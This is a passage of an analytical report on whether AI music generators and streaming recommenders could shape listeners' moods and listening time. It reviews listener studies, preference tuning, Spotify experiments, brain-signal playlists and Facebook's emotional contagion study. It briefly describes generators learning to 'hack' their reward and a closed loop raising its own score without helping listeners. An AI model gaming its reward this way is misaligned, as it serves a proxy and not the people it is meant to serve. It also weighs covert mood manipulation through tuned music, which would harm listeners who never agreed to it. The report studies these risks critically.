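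Qi, Song and Yu (2026), in *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, found a clearer advantage for human music in perceived emotion. They asked 283 students without formal musical training to identify the emotion in 16 pieces composed by humans and 16 generated by Suno. The students were more accurate for human music by 25 percentage points for rage, 22 for ecstasy and 17 for terror. The difference for grief was only 4 points and could have been due to chance.

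This can be consistent with Go and colleagues' finding that generators convey high-arousal emotions best, because a generator may convey rage better than sadness and still be further behind human composers on rage. The human and AI pieces also weren't matched for style or production, so the size of the gap depends partly on which pieces the researchers chose.

By contrast, people reported more arousal with AI music than with human music in Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*. They showed 88 people 14 short videos with either human film music or one of two sets of soundtracks from the generator Stable Audio. On nine-point scales, average arousal was 4.9 with the human music and 5.4 and 5.6 with the AI sets, while valence was about the same in all three groups. People's pupils were wider with the AI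 music, but for one of the AI sets, skin measurements suggested lower arousal than with the human music.

The difference in arousal is probably less certain than the statistics make it look. Each person heard only one kind of soundtrack, so each group had about 30 people. The reported significance matches the result of treating their roughly 400 ratings as if each came from a different person. Part of the gap could be due to one group happening to include more people who tend to give high ratings.

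Another study with results in favour of AI is *How Generative Music Affects the ISO Principle-Based Emotion-Focused Therapy*, in which Bao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made 18 people sad with film clips and then played them three one-minute piano pieces. Average valence rose by 2.8 to 3.9 points after AI music, depending on the order of the pieces, and by 2.3 to 3.1 points after human music. However, the comparison wasn't fair. The AI pieces were the ones 115 other listeners had ranked most effective, whereas the researchers picked the positive and negative human pieces at random from a collection. The study also had no condition without music, so some of the sadness may have worn off on its own.

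He and Sun reviewed 18 listener studies and concluded that the evidence supports neither the claim that AI music can't move people nor the claim that people respond to it just as they do to human music. In one of them, by Chen and Collins, 101 people struggled to tell AI-made Japanese pop from human-made pop but judged the human music more emotionally intense. Most of the 18 studies used short excerpts, so they can't show whether people become attached to AI music over months. Beliefs about who made a song may also affect responses, although Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, found no such effect among 400 listeners.

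Generated music can therefore produce feelings during a short session, but it's unclear whether it does this less well than human music, or by how much. Some of the evidence is also out of date, and newer systems may do better. Fišer and colleagues used a generator from spring 2024, and Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri ran their experiment in September 2024.

### Tuning a generator on people's reactions

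Developers can also train a generator on people's reactions instead of specifying an emotion themselves. The pioneering system was MusicRL, from 2024. Its developers collected users' choices between pairs of clips and used them to adjust MusicLM, an existing generator, according to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025).

*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent version of this approach. People compared songs from the generator on three qualities: musicality, accuracy of the lyrics, and fit with the prompt. For each quality, the developers trained a reward model, a second network that gives every song a score. Training aims to minimise the following loss, averaged over many pairs:

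loss = −log σ(score of preferred song − score of rejected song)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people will choose the preferred song. If the reward model gives the preferred song a score of 2 and the rejected song a score of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the model more strongly. After training, the reward model can estimate how people would judge songs that nobody has compared.

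WanSong's developers used these scores to adjust the generator in two stages. They first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the generator more likely to produce songs like the preferred ones and less likely to produce songs like the rejected ones. They then used ReFL, which changes the generator directly to raise its reward score. ReFL can improve fine details, but according to the report, it is easier to "hack", meaning the generator may learn to produce sounds that score well without being better music.

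Other developers have reduced the need for human judges. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses automatic measures of sound quality, musical consistency and fit with the prompt to choose the examples the generator learns from. *TuneJury* (2026) is an openly available measure of musical preference for the same kind of work. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) gives the generator the desired preference score as an input, like a prompt. The correlation between the requested score and the resulting music's score was 0.44 to 0.52 across the five designs tested.

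None of these systems is designed to evoke a particular feeling. If people often prefer a track they consider less emotionally effective, as they did in Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, tuning on preferences may produce popular music without giving the developer much control over mood.

### From ratings to listening time

A company could use the same methods to increase listening time. In the standard theory of preference tuning, a penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of training is then:

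new probability of a song ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β keeps the generator closer to the original. The reward can be any number that the company can estimate, such as a predicted rating or the expected number of minutes before the listener stops. Suppose a generator can make only two songs, with equal probability at the start, and β is 1:

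| | Predicted rating | Expected minutes | Probability after tuning on rating | Probability after tuning on minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 4 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Song B | 3 | 3 | 27% | 73% |

The method is the same in both cases, but the generator learns to favour a different song. Developers could also train the reward model on play data, treating finished tracks as preferred songs and skipped tracks as rejected ones.

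Tuning a generator to maximize listening minutes could lead it to exploit surprise, just as it could with a recommender. It could also make the music blander. In Cheung and colleagues' experiment with pop chords, more surprising chords were usually less pleasant, so if people skip music they find unpleasant, the generator would learn to avoid such chords. A track that put people to sleep might also score very well, because sleeping listeners wouldn't turn it off. These predictions come from the formula, not from observing a real system.

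Nobody appears to have published a music generator trained to raise engagement through surprise. In the closest proposal, *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) suggest that future generators could use measures of value, novelty and surprise as training objectives. They aim to increase creativity rather than listening time, and they haven't tested the measures against human judgments. They mention an earlier design in which one program learns to produce events that violate the predictions of a second program, which stands in for the audience. That design comes close to training a generator to surprise, but it doesn't involve human listening time.

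Rossignol and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salamanca and others in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces. Their ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable. Music generated to have higher computed surprise might therefore just sound unusual, without giving listeners the feeling of a cadence that doesn't resolve as expected.

Researchers have shown they can control computed surprise in piano music, influence how exciting generated music sounds, and tune generators towards what people prefer. Combining these techniques doesn't look especially difficult, but it is much less clear that the result would keep anyone listening. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to music from the same generator with different surprise curves, then comparing how long they listened. The number of notes per second would have to stay the same, because otherwise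 a difference in listening time might only mean that people preferred busier music.

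## What do streaming services optimise, and does it keep people listening?

Streaming services train their recommenders mainly on engagement. Their own experiments show that this can increase listening, at least in the part of the app being tested. Engagement measures what people play, not how they feel, but services also use mood to name playlists and sell advertising.

### How a recommender builds a playlist

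A recommender has many millions of tracks to choose from, so it usually first retrieves a pool of candidates, for example by genre, and then ranks them by how well it predicts each will do.

*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Spotify built for the second stage. A listener picks a type of music, such as indie pop, and the system selects and orders tracks from the pool for that type. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to fill a 30-track playlist from 1,000 candidates, so the system chooses one track at a time.

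It learned to choose through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The program practised on simulated listeners instead of real ones. To create them, the researchers trained a user model on real sessions in which the songs had played in random order. The model predicts whether a person will finish a track, skip it, or listen beyond a set number of seconds. The program's reward for each track is the predicted probability that the listener finishes it, and it estimates the value of playing a track as follows:

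value of a track = probability of finishing it + γ × value of the best track to play next

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives to the rest of the session. Suppose γ is 0.9. A listener has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a loud song, and the best track after it is worth 0.4. A calmer song has a 70 per cent chance, and the best track after it is worth 0.6. The loud song's value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16 and the calmer song's is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24, so the program plays the calmer song first.

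A system like this could learn to use one song to prepare the listener for the next, much as a composer prepares a cadence. The version Spotify tested could not, because its user model's predictions did not depend on which tracks had already played. The researchers also had a user model that took the order into account and predicted better, but it made training much harder. Without it, the best possible strategy was to play the tracks the listener was most likely to finish. In simulations with public data, the program achieved 1.9 predicted completions out of 15 tracks, compared with 2.5 for a plain ranking by likelihood of completion.

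Spotify then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. It lasted a week and covered 2 million people, divided between the existing system and four alternatives. Compared with the existing system, the new program had these results per session:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks completed | +10.2% | −26.8% to +47.1% |
| Share of started tracks completed | +5.4% | −14.8% to +25.6% |
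| Skip rate | −7.8% | −23.5% to +7.9% |
| Session length | +8.9% | −19.0% to +36.8% |

Every interval includes zero, so the test can't show whether the new program was better or worse than the old system. The abstract reports better results than "baseline methods", but one of these was putting the tracks in random order.

Tomasi and colleagues use completed tracks as a proxy for satisfaction, but this is crude because a track also plays to the end when the listener has left the room. Services also look at average listening time and the number of days a person uses the app, and a reward can include adding a song to one's favourites. Like completed tracks, these are easier to record than how a listener feels.

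### Optimising for habits

A track that people finish today may not bring them back next month. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that companies still train recommenders almost entirely on short-term measures, mainly because long-term effects are so noisy. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. It is also hard to tell which recommendation led to a habit, and separate teams run the home page, search and playlists.

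Their solution, which Spotify uses for podcasts, is to predict whether a listener will form a habit with a particular show. In simplified form, the calculation is:

long-term value = chance of trying the show × extra future listening if the person tries it

Suppose 20 per cent of people would try show A and then listen for one extra hour over the next two months. Only 10 per cent would try show B, but they would listen for five extra hours. A recommender that maximises first plays would choose A, but one that maximises listening over the two months would choose B, because it adds an average of 0.5 hours per person, compared with 0.2 for A.

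In one test, this approach led the people it affected to spend 81 per cent more time over 60 days on listening that Spotify attributed to recommendations. Much listening doesn't start with a recommendation, so their total use of Spotify didn't necessarily rise by that much. A larger test also found improvements across the whole app.

Podcasts easily become a habit because new episodes give people a reason to return. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) points out that listeners can also form habits around an album or a playlist. If a service optimised music for such habits, it would reward something closer to attachment than to a momentary reaction. The calculation would be the same whether the attachment came from surprising chords, a singer's voice or a morning routine.

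### Surprise between tracks and within them

Recommender researchers have their own measures of surprise. They often calculate novelty, meaning how unfamiliar a track is likely to be, as the negative logarithm of the share of listeners who have played it. A song that one listener in ten has played scores 3.3 bits, and a song that one in a thousand has played scores 10. Serendipity also requires the listener to like the track. One way to measure it is to count the recommendations people enjoyed that a simple system, such as a popularity chart, would not have made.

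The novelty formula is the same as the one for the surprise of a note or chord, but it measures how obscure a song is, so a song can score as highly novel even if its harmony is completely predictable. SoundCloud's *Introducing Suggested Tracks* asks "Can a machine surprise you?" and means surprise by an unexpected song, which the company calls "digital serendipity".

A music recommender has to balance playing known favourites, which is safe, against trying new songs that might become favourites. People replay music far more than they rewatch films, and Tomasi and colleagues say this makes the balance harder to strike in music than in other media.

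Some services measure whether they broaden people's listening. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a generative model that proposes additional podcasts, which the usual ranking system then scores alongside the others. In a 21-day test, streams of podcasts outside people's habits rose by 5.4 per cent, and such streams from shows new to them rose by 14.3 per cent. Overall engagement did not fall, so a service can increase novelty without any apparent drawback, at least for podcasts over three weeks.

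It is unclear whether any service uses note-level surprise as a signal. Tomasi and colleagues give tempo and key as examples of the musical features available to a recommender, but don't list surprise. They give only a few examples in one paper, so this is weak evidence about Spotify and no evidence about its competitors.

### What happened when Spotify personalised podcasts

The most informative public experiment on personalisation and listening also concerns podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed a test on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, these users saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country. For the treatment group,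 a neural network chose ten podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The only aim was to increase podcast listening.

Personalisation increased the average number of podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. The absolute gain was small, because the control group averaged only 0.077 streams per person. Personalisation added 0.022, or about one extra stream for every 45 people.

All of the gain came from more people trying podcasts. The number of people who streamed at least one rose by 36 per cent. The number of streams rose by less, so the average podcast listener in the treatment group played slightly fewer. The design may partly explain this, since the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The experiment is good evidence that personal recommendations can get people to try something, but it provides little evidence about whether they can hold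 someone's attention for hours.

The researchers measured the diversity of each person's listening with entropy, the same formula used to measure a listener's uncertainty about the next note. Here the probabilities are the shares of a person's streams in each of 13 podcast categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their streams equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Among people who streamed podcasts, the average was 11.5 per cent lower with personalisation, at about 0.55 instead of 0.62. This is roughly equivalent to using 1.7 categories equally instead of 1.9. One table in the paper shows an increase, but its numbers match the stated percentage only if the two groups are swapped.

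This comparison isn't purely causal, because the treatment group included newcomers who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast anyway, and found a similar fall of 0.07. That estimate relies on guessing who those people were from their age, gender and how long they had held an account. As each listener's choices became narrower, differences between listeners grew by 6 per cent.

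Personalisation also increased streams from other parts of the app by 10 per cent, which suggests that it affected what people looked for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. In the first few weeks, there was little sign that a fortnight of recommendations had changed people's habits. Later data are of little use for judging lasting effects, because Spotify first removed the row and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalised version.

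These results may not carry over to music, where most people already have favourites. An observational study of Spotify by Anderson and others, cited by Holtz and colleagues, found that people's listening was more diverse when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose for them. People with more diverse listening were also less likely to leave the service. That could be because keen music fans explore more and keep their subscriptions. But if diversity does make people stay, a service that narrows their listening to gain a few streams would be working against its own interests.

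### Recommenders that take instructions

Newer recommenders let people say what they want, or turn the service's data about them into an instruction. *Climber-Pilot* (2026) describes a model for the Chinese service NetEase Cloud Music that can retrieve tracks for a requested genre. A simpler version retrieved tracks regardless of genre and then removed those that didn't fit, leaving only about 40 per cent. Giving the full model the genre as an instruction raised the rate of likes by 4.1 per cent in a two-week test.

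*MuChator* (2026) presents a conversational recommender for Douyin Music, a service from the company behind TikTok. Its recommendations covered 51 per cent of the catalogue, compared with at most 42 per cent for the other models. Coverage is another measure of variety, but it describes the system's whole output, not any one person's experience. The stated purpose of the month-long live test was to assess "platform revenue".

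A request makes the listener's goal explicit but leaves the service a lot of choice. Thousands of tracks might suit someone who asks for calm piano music, and the service can recommend the ones it predicts people will play longest.

Some evidence suggests that such tools increase music listening. *Melo* (2026) reports a test on about a million NetEase users, half of whom had access to Muse Mix, a playlist feature built on a large language model. In that half, a measure of how many people kept using playlists rose by over 2 percentage points, and playlist engagement rose by over a minute. *Melo* interprets this as a sign that the feature attracted new listening, because the figures cover all playlist products, not just Muse Mix. But people could have moved from albums or search to playlists without listening more overall. The control group also had no substitute for Muse Mix, so the gain could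 come from an extra feature on the screen rather than from better music choices.

Words alone can affect engagement. *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement improved significantly when the streaming service Deezer added AI-written captions to its personalised Daily Mix playlists, although the captions did not change the recommendations. In a similar test, described in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026), YouTube Music replaced stock phrases such as "For Fans of" a given artist with explanations written by a language model. That test also added new recommendations, so it can't separate the effect of the words from that of the music.

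The Deezer result matters for any claim that a service has made its music more compelling, because a better description, a more prominent button or a new feature can increase listening without changing the notes people hear.

### Mood playlists, advertising and a patent

Services can learn about listeners' moods without emotion-recognition software, because people choose playlists for sleep, concentration or a workout. In 2015, Spotify began to let advertisers target people according to the moods and activities of the playlists they were playing. A playlist is only a clue to a person's state of mind, because someone in a good mood can play a sad playlist.

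A patent granted to Spotify in January 2021 describes analysing speech and background noise to infer a person's emotional state, age, gender or accent, and using the results to recommend content. The digital-rights group Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology. Spotify replied in April 2021 that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to do so. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent is not evidence of deployment, and Spotify's reply is evidence against it. But the reply is now more than five years old and covers only the technology in that patent.

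Commissioned mood music involves no measurement of listeners. In *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly describes a Spotify programme known internally as Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied inexpensive tracks, often under invented artist names, for playlists that people tend to leave on in the background. Pelly reports that by 2023 these tracks made up nearly all of the music on more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Deep Sleep". Spotify has denied encouraging staff to add such tracks to playlists.

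One jazz musician who recorded this kind of music told Pelly that the usual feedback was to play more simply. If that is typical, commercial pressure makes background music less surprising. Tuning a music generator to increase listening time might have the same effect. But the financial gain Pelly describes comes from using cheaper tracks and doesn't depend on anyone listening longer.

Background listening also gives the service more influence over what people hear. MIDiA Research's *The Music Industry’s Personalization Paradox* (2026) argues that people who rely on a platform to choose their music become more attached to the platform than to any artist, and often don't know what they are listening to. This is an analyst's opinion, but it would explain why a service could replace one pianist with another on a sleep playlist with few complaints.

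### Services that both make and choose music

Suno, the company behind one of the generators in the listener studies, already has both a music generator and a recommender in one service. Suno's *What is the Explore page?* describes a section of its app with personalised playlists and trending songs that users have published.

Suno also learns from its users' tastes. Its *What's New* page describes Listen & Rank, which gives people free credits for rating other users' clips and uses the ratings to improve the generator. In *Suno v5.5* (Shulman, 2026), the company's chief executive announced My Taste, which learns each person's favourite genres and the moods they keep returning to. Suno applies these preferences when someone uses its Magic Wand feature to help create a song.

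In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive said that the company feeds preference data back into its models through reinforcement learning. The interviewer suggested that music companies can use such data more freely than chatbot makers, who have to worry about sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, and Shulman agreed completely. But a music generator can still learn to "hack" its reward, even though a song has few facts to get wrong.

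Shulman also gave a reason to doubt that preference data offers much control over engagement. When test listeners prefer a new model by 10 or 15 per cent, that figure may be a poor guide to how much use increases after release. Suno is also an unusual setting for passive influence, since 90 per cent of its daily users create something. The company describes using ratings and preferences to tune its generator, but doesn't describe using listening time or return visits.

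At its investor day in May 2026, Spotify described itself as moving from recommendation "into an era of generation", MIDiA Research reports. Its users can already generate personal podcasts. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, describes a planned tool that would let subscribers remix songs by participating artists, for example by turning a folk song into a dance track. Spotify is also working on a way to include these remixes in playlists.

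For now, Spotify by default doesn't recommend music from "AI Personas", its term for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), the label concerns the artist's identity and not how the music was made, so the rule doesn't exclude a real musician who uses a generator. It might not exclude a subscriber's remix of a real artist's song either. If Spotify began recommending such remixes to other people, it could learn which versions of a song kept them listening. Subscribers would still decide which remixes to make, unless Spotify also began generating versions itself.

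## Can music chosen by a machine change a listener's mood?

In the laboratory, music can make people happier, sadder or calmer for a few minutes. One small experiment also suggests that a computer can pick songs that give a particular person more pleasure. It is much less clear whether a machine could change the mood of people who haven't asked for it, in ordinary life, for long enough to matter. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with music, so some of the evidence must come from other media.

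### A playlist that responds to the brain

The closest experiment is the closed loop in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, by Kondoh and colleagues (2025). Twenty-four people in Japan each supplied three songs that had given them chills. They heard 90 seconds of each of their own songs and of three songs supplied by another participant. They pressed a key whenever they had chills and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. As they listened, earphones with built-in electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity from inside their ears.

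The researchers then trained two models for each person. The first, a model of taste, predicted pleasure from the sound of the six songs. It used VGGish, a neural network from Google that converts each moment of a recording into 128 numbers. The second used patterns in the brain signals to distinguish the person's own songs from the other participant's. It was right 74 per cent of the time on four-second stretches of signal held back from training.

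That figure is probably too high. The stretches overlapped by half, and the researchers split them randomly between training and testing, so a test stretch would usually have shared part of its signal with the training data. All the stretches from each song also had the same label. The model could therefore have learned to recognise particular songs, or to tell familiar music from unfamiliar, without detecting pleasure.

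The taste model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts, and the system used the ranking to build four playlists of seven songs for each person. Two playlists drew on the top of the ranking to raise pleasure, and two drew on the bottom to lower it. In one playlist of each kind, the system estimated the listener's pleasure from the brain signals during each song, retrained the taste model on the estimate and updated the ranking before choosing the next song. The other two playlists used the original ranking throughout. These were the average results for the 20 people in the final analysis:

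| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with brain signals | 10.5 | 69 |
| Raise pleasure, without brain signals | 9.5 | 60 |
| Lower pleasure, without brain signals | 6.3 | 51 |
| Lower pleasure, with brain signals | 4.9 | 49 |

The playlist that used brain signals to raise pleasure got significantly higher pleasure ratings than both of the playlists meant to lower it. It did not significantly beat the playlist that tried to raise pleasure without brain signals, on either chills or pleasure. The difference in pleasure was 9.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval −3.6 to 22.5), so the brain signals may have helped a lot or not at all.

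When the system didn't use brain signals, even the playlists meant to raise and lower pleasure did not differ significantly. This result matters more for streaming, because streaming services don't have their listeners' brain signals. Kondoh and colleagues liken this version to the way Spotify recommends songs from listening histories. The comparison somewhat understates what Spotify can do, since it can learn a person's taste from years of listening instead of six songs.

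The researchers also argue that the brain signals helped, because decoded pleasure (the second model's estimate of pleasure) was higher with them than without them. But the system chose songs to raise that estimate, so the result mainly shows that it succeeded at its own objective. In the published estimates, the playlist that people rated second best had the lowest decoded pleasure of the four, although most of the differences were uncertain. A closed loop can apparently improve its own measure without doing much for the listener, just as a generator can learn to "hack" its reward.

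After each playlist, people also rated how they felt at that moment, which is the experiment's closest measure of mood. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their comfort at 69 after the brain-updated playlist meant to raise pleasure and at 57 after the one meant to lower it. Their arousal ratings were 66 and 48, respectively. Both differences were significant, but people didn't rate their mood before each playlist or hours later.

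Playing people's known favourites is much simpler than choosing music by measuring their brains, and may please them more. In the first part of the experiment, people's own songs gave them an average of 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86, in no more than half the listening time. The comparison favours these songs, though, because people had picked them for their chills and the researchers played the most affecting passages where they could.

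The system ranked songs by their acoustic features and never calculated how surprising they were, so the experiment can't show whether surprise is useful for choosing music. The earphones came from VIE, a Japanese company, and the declaration of interests describes the authors as VIE employees, though the paper also lists university affiliations.

### Commercial products that promise a better mood

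Several companies already sell music that is supposed to improve people's moods. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (Venkatesan, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) found 22 such products in January 2025 that advertised a scientific basis. At least four adjusted or selected music using data from wearable sensors. Only four of the 22 had links to peer-reviewed research that isolated the effect of the music on stress, anxiety or mood.

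One of these four, AlphaBeats, uses music as feedback to train people to produce more alpha waves, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. In a study of 50 people, four weeks of training significantly increased alpha waves but did not change how stressed or relaxed people said they were. Two studies of athletes, with 13 and 41 participants, also found no significant effect on mood. As with the playlists, changing a brain signal did not reliably change the feeling associated with it.

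The evidence for another product, Spiritune, is more encouraging. Orpella, Bowling and colleagues had 196 adults do a mental task for ten minutes while listening to Spiritune's music for work, pop hits, a popular "deep focus" playlist or office noise. Mood improved most with Spiritune's music, whose composers use features such as tempo to move listeners from anxious to energised. This is good evidence for a short-term effect, but it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a working day or continue after weeks of hearing the same kind of music.

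Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to judge how well such products work in real life. They have some stake in the answer, since Venkatesan is affiliated with Universal Music Group and Bowling is a co-author of the review.

### Does music reduce stress?

Research on music and stress is much more extensive. *Effects of music interventions on stress-related outcomes* combined the results of 104 randomised trials, which had 9,617 participants in total. Music reduced physical signs of stress, such as heart rate and blood pressure, by 0.38 standard deviations, and feelings such as anxiety and restlessness by about 0.55. If stress follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.55 means the average person who had music felt less stressed than about 71 per cent of those who didn't.

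However, many of these trials took place in hospitals or therapy, and some involved a trained music therapist. Patients waiting for an operation may have more anxiety to relieve than someone listening at home. They also probably knew that the music was meant to calm them. That belief could account for part of the benefit, and listeners wouldn't have it if an AI tuned their music covertly.

*Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) looked at a situation closer to everyday listening. It combined 14 experiments in which 706 healthy adults did something stressful, such as mental arithmetic or an impromptu presentation, and then were given either music or a comparison such as silence or an audiobook. The average benefit of music was 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.52, so the true effect could be zero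 or as large as the physical effect in the bigger analysis. The results varied a lot between experiments and seemed to depend on the type of music, its tempo and who chose it.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and cognitive performance*, covers 32 studies, half about listening and half about structured programmes. Most of the listening studies found small to moderate reductions in anxiety and depressive symptoms and slight gains in wellbeing. But some only observed people's habits, so they can't show that the music caused the improvement.

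### How long does the feeling last?

Even if music changes how someone feels, the feeling may not last long enough to count as a mood. In *Emotional Induction Through Music*, Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues (2019) measured listeners' feelings after the music stopped. Thirty-four Portuguese students heard three minutes each of a Bach Brandenburg concerto, a slow, sad adagio attributed to Albinoni, and a Steve Reich piece meant to be neutral. After each piece, they sat in silence for six minutes and described their feelings every minute.

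Bach and Albinoni had the intended effect on more than 79 per cent of the students. The Reich left 12 people with positive feelings, 11 with negative ones and only 11 neutral, so the same recording can affect people differently. Of the 24 students who responded as intended to both the happy and the sad music, most described their feelings as neutral again after about two minutes.

The listeners' skin conductance stayed above its starting level for all six minutes, so the body may take longer to settle than people report. But Ribeiro and colleagues measured the starting level only once, at the beginning of a session of about 40 minutes, so part of the rise could be gradual drift unrelated to the music.

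Other experiments suggest that the feelings fade quickly. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, people were happier after happy music than after sad music, but the difference had disappeared about ten minutes later, after they had made a series of choices between lotteries. *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media* summarises mixed results from other ways of changing mood. One method had no detectable effect after a ten-minute wait, while feelings from film clips sometimes lasted through a further task. According to *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, film clips change feelings by 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations on average, but we can infer little about the rest of the day from a large effect straight after a clip.

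Streaming differs from these experiments because the music doesn't have to stop. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which one group heard happy music and another heard sad music throughout a 90-minute session. The effect weakened with time, but the groups still differed at the end. A streaming service could perhaps maintain a mood for as long as someone kept listening, though the change might wear off soon afterwards.

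There is less evidence about longer periods. Venkatesan and colleagues describe a trial with 113 patients in which those who had a 30-minute music session were less anxious and depressed when they left intensive care than those who had not. Ninety days later, the groups no longer differed significantly. The effect of one session was unlikely to last that long, but reviewers of repeated sessions are also cautious. *Music therapy for the treatment of anxiety* (2025) concludes that long-term effects need more research.

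### People choose music to suit their mood

Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose what they hear, and the choice may depend on how they already feel. Adiasto and colleagues cite research suggesting that people select music to regulate their feelings. Streaming logs can therefore be very misleading about music's effects, even if the service also asks its customers about their moods.

Suppose half of a service's listeners are calm and rate their mood at 7 out of 10, while the other half are stressed and rate it at 4. In the first scenario below, quiet music has no effect on mood, and people choose it to match the mood they are already in. In the second, quiet music raises anyone's mood by one point, and people choose it mainly when they are stressed.

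| | Who plays quiet music | Average mood with quiet music | Average mood with other music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet music has no effect | 80% of calm people, 20% of stressed people | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Quiet music adds 1 point | 20% of calm people, 80% of stressed people | 5.6 | 6.4 |

In the first scenario, music that has no effect seems to improve mood by 1.8 points, while in the second, helpful music seems to worsen it by 0.8. Real listeners probably do some of both, so we can't tell from the averages alone whether they overstate or understate the music's effect. Asking people about their mood before they press play would help, but it wouldn't account for those who might choose quiet music because they expect a quiet evening.

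Assigning music at random solves this problem but creates another by removing the listener's choice, which may be part of how music affects mood. Adiasto and colleagues mention the theory that picking one's own music after a stressful event restores a sense of control. A listener's taste can also reverse the effect of music. In a study of 90 young adults that Venkatesan and colleagues cite, heavy metal generally made people feel worse, but it made some of its fans feel more cheerful and serene. A playlist designed to upset the average listener could therefore improve those fans' moods.

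Choice also gives listeners some protection. Someone who wants to cheer up can skip a gloomy song, whatever the service intends. This protection is probably weaker when the music is playing in the background.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known attempt to change people's feelings without telling them took place on Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that altered the News Feed, the main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people during one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. The share hidden varied from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the person, and control groups had a similar number of posts removed at random.

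The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these changes were 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001, but its other statistics imply about 0.01, so 0.001 may be a misprint.

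In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, Facebook slightly changed how people expressed themselves, and a change in mood is only one possible reason. The researchers interpret the results as evidence that friends' posts affect people's moods, but they measured words and never asked anyone how they felt. A person whose feed is full of good news may write "congratulations" more often, or pick up a cheerful tone, without being any happier. Word counts also miss irony and a lot of context.

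People also wrote less when their feeds contained less emotion. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 per cent fewer words. A company that wanted people to post more would therefore have a reason to show them emotional material, even if it did not care about their moods.

The experiment caused a dispute about consent. The researchers had not asked users to take part and relied on the data policy that everyone accepts when opening a Facebook account. Cornell University, where Guillory was a student and Hancock worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014, Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US government's rules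 on research with human subjects, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Ferrara and Yang (2015) tried to avoid this problem in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*. They observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw, because large-scale manipulation has unknown consequences for the people involved. They used a statistical baseline to account for some other explanations. Observation is safer for users but makes cause and effect harder to establish, for the same reason that streaming logs do. An outside researcher who wanted to test covert mood changes with music would face the same trade-off, whereas a company can run the experiment as a routine product test.

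### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

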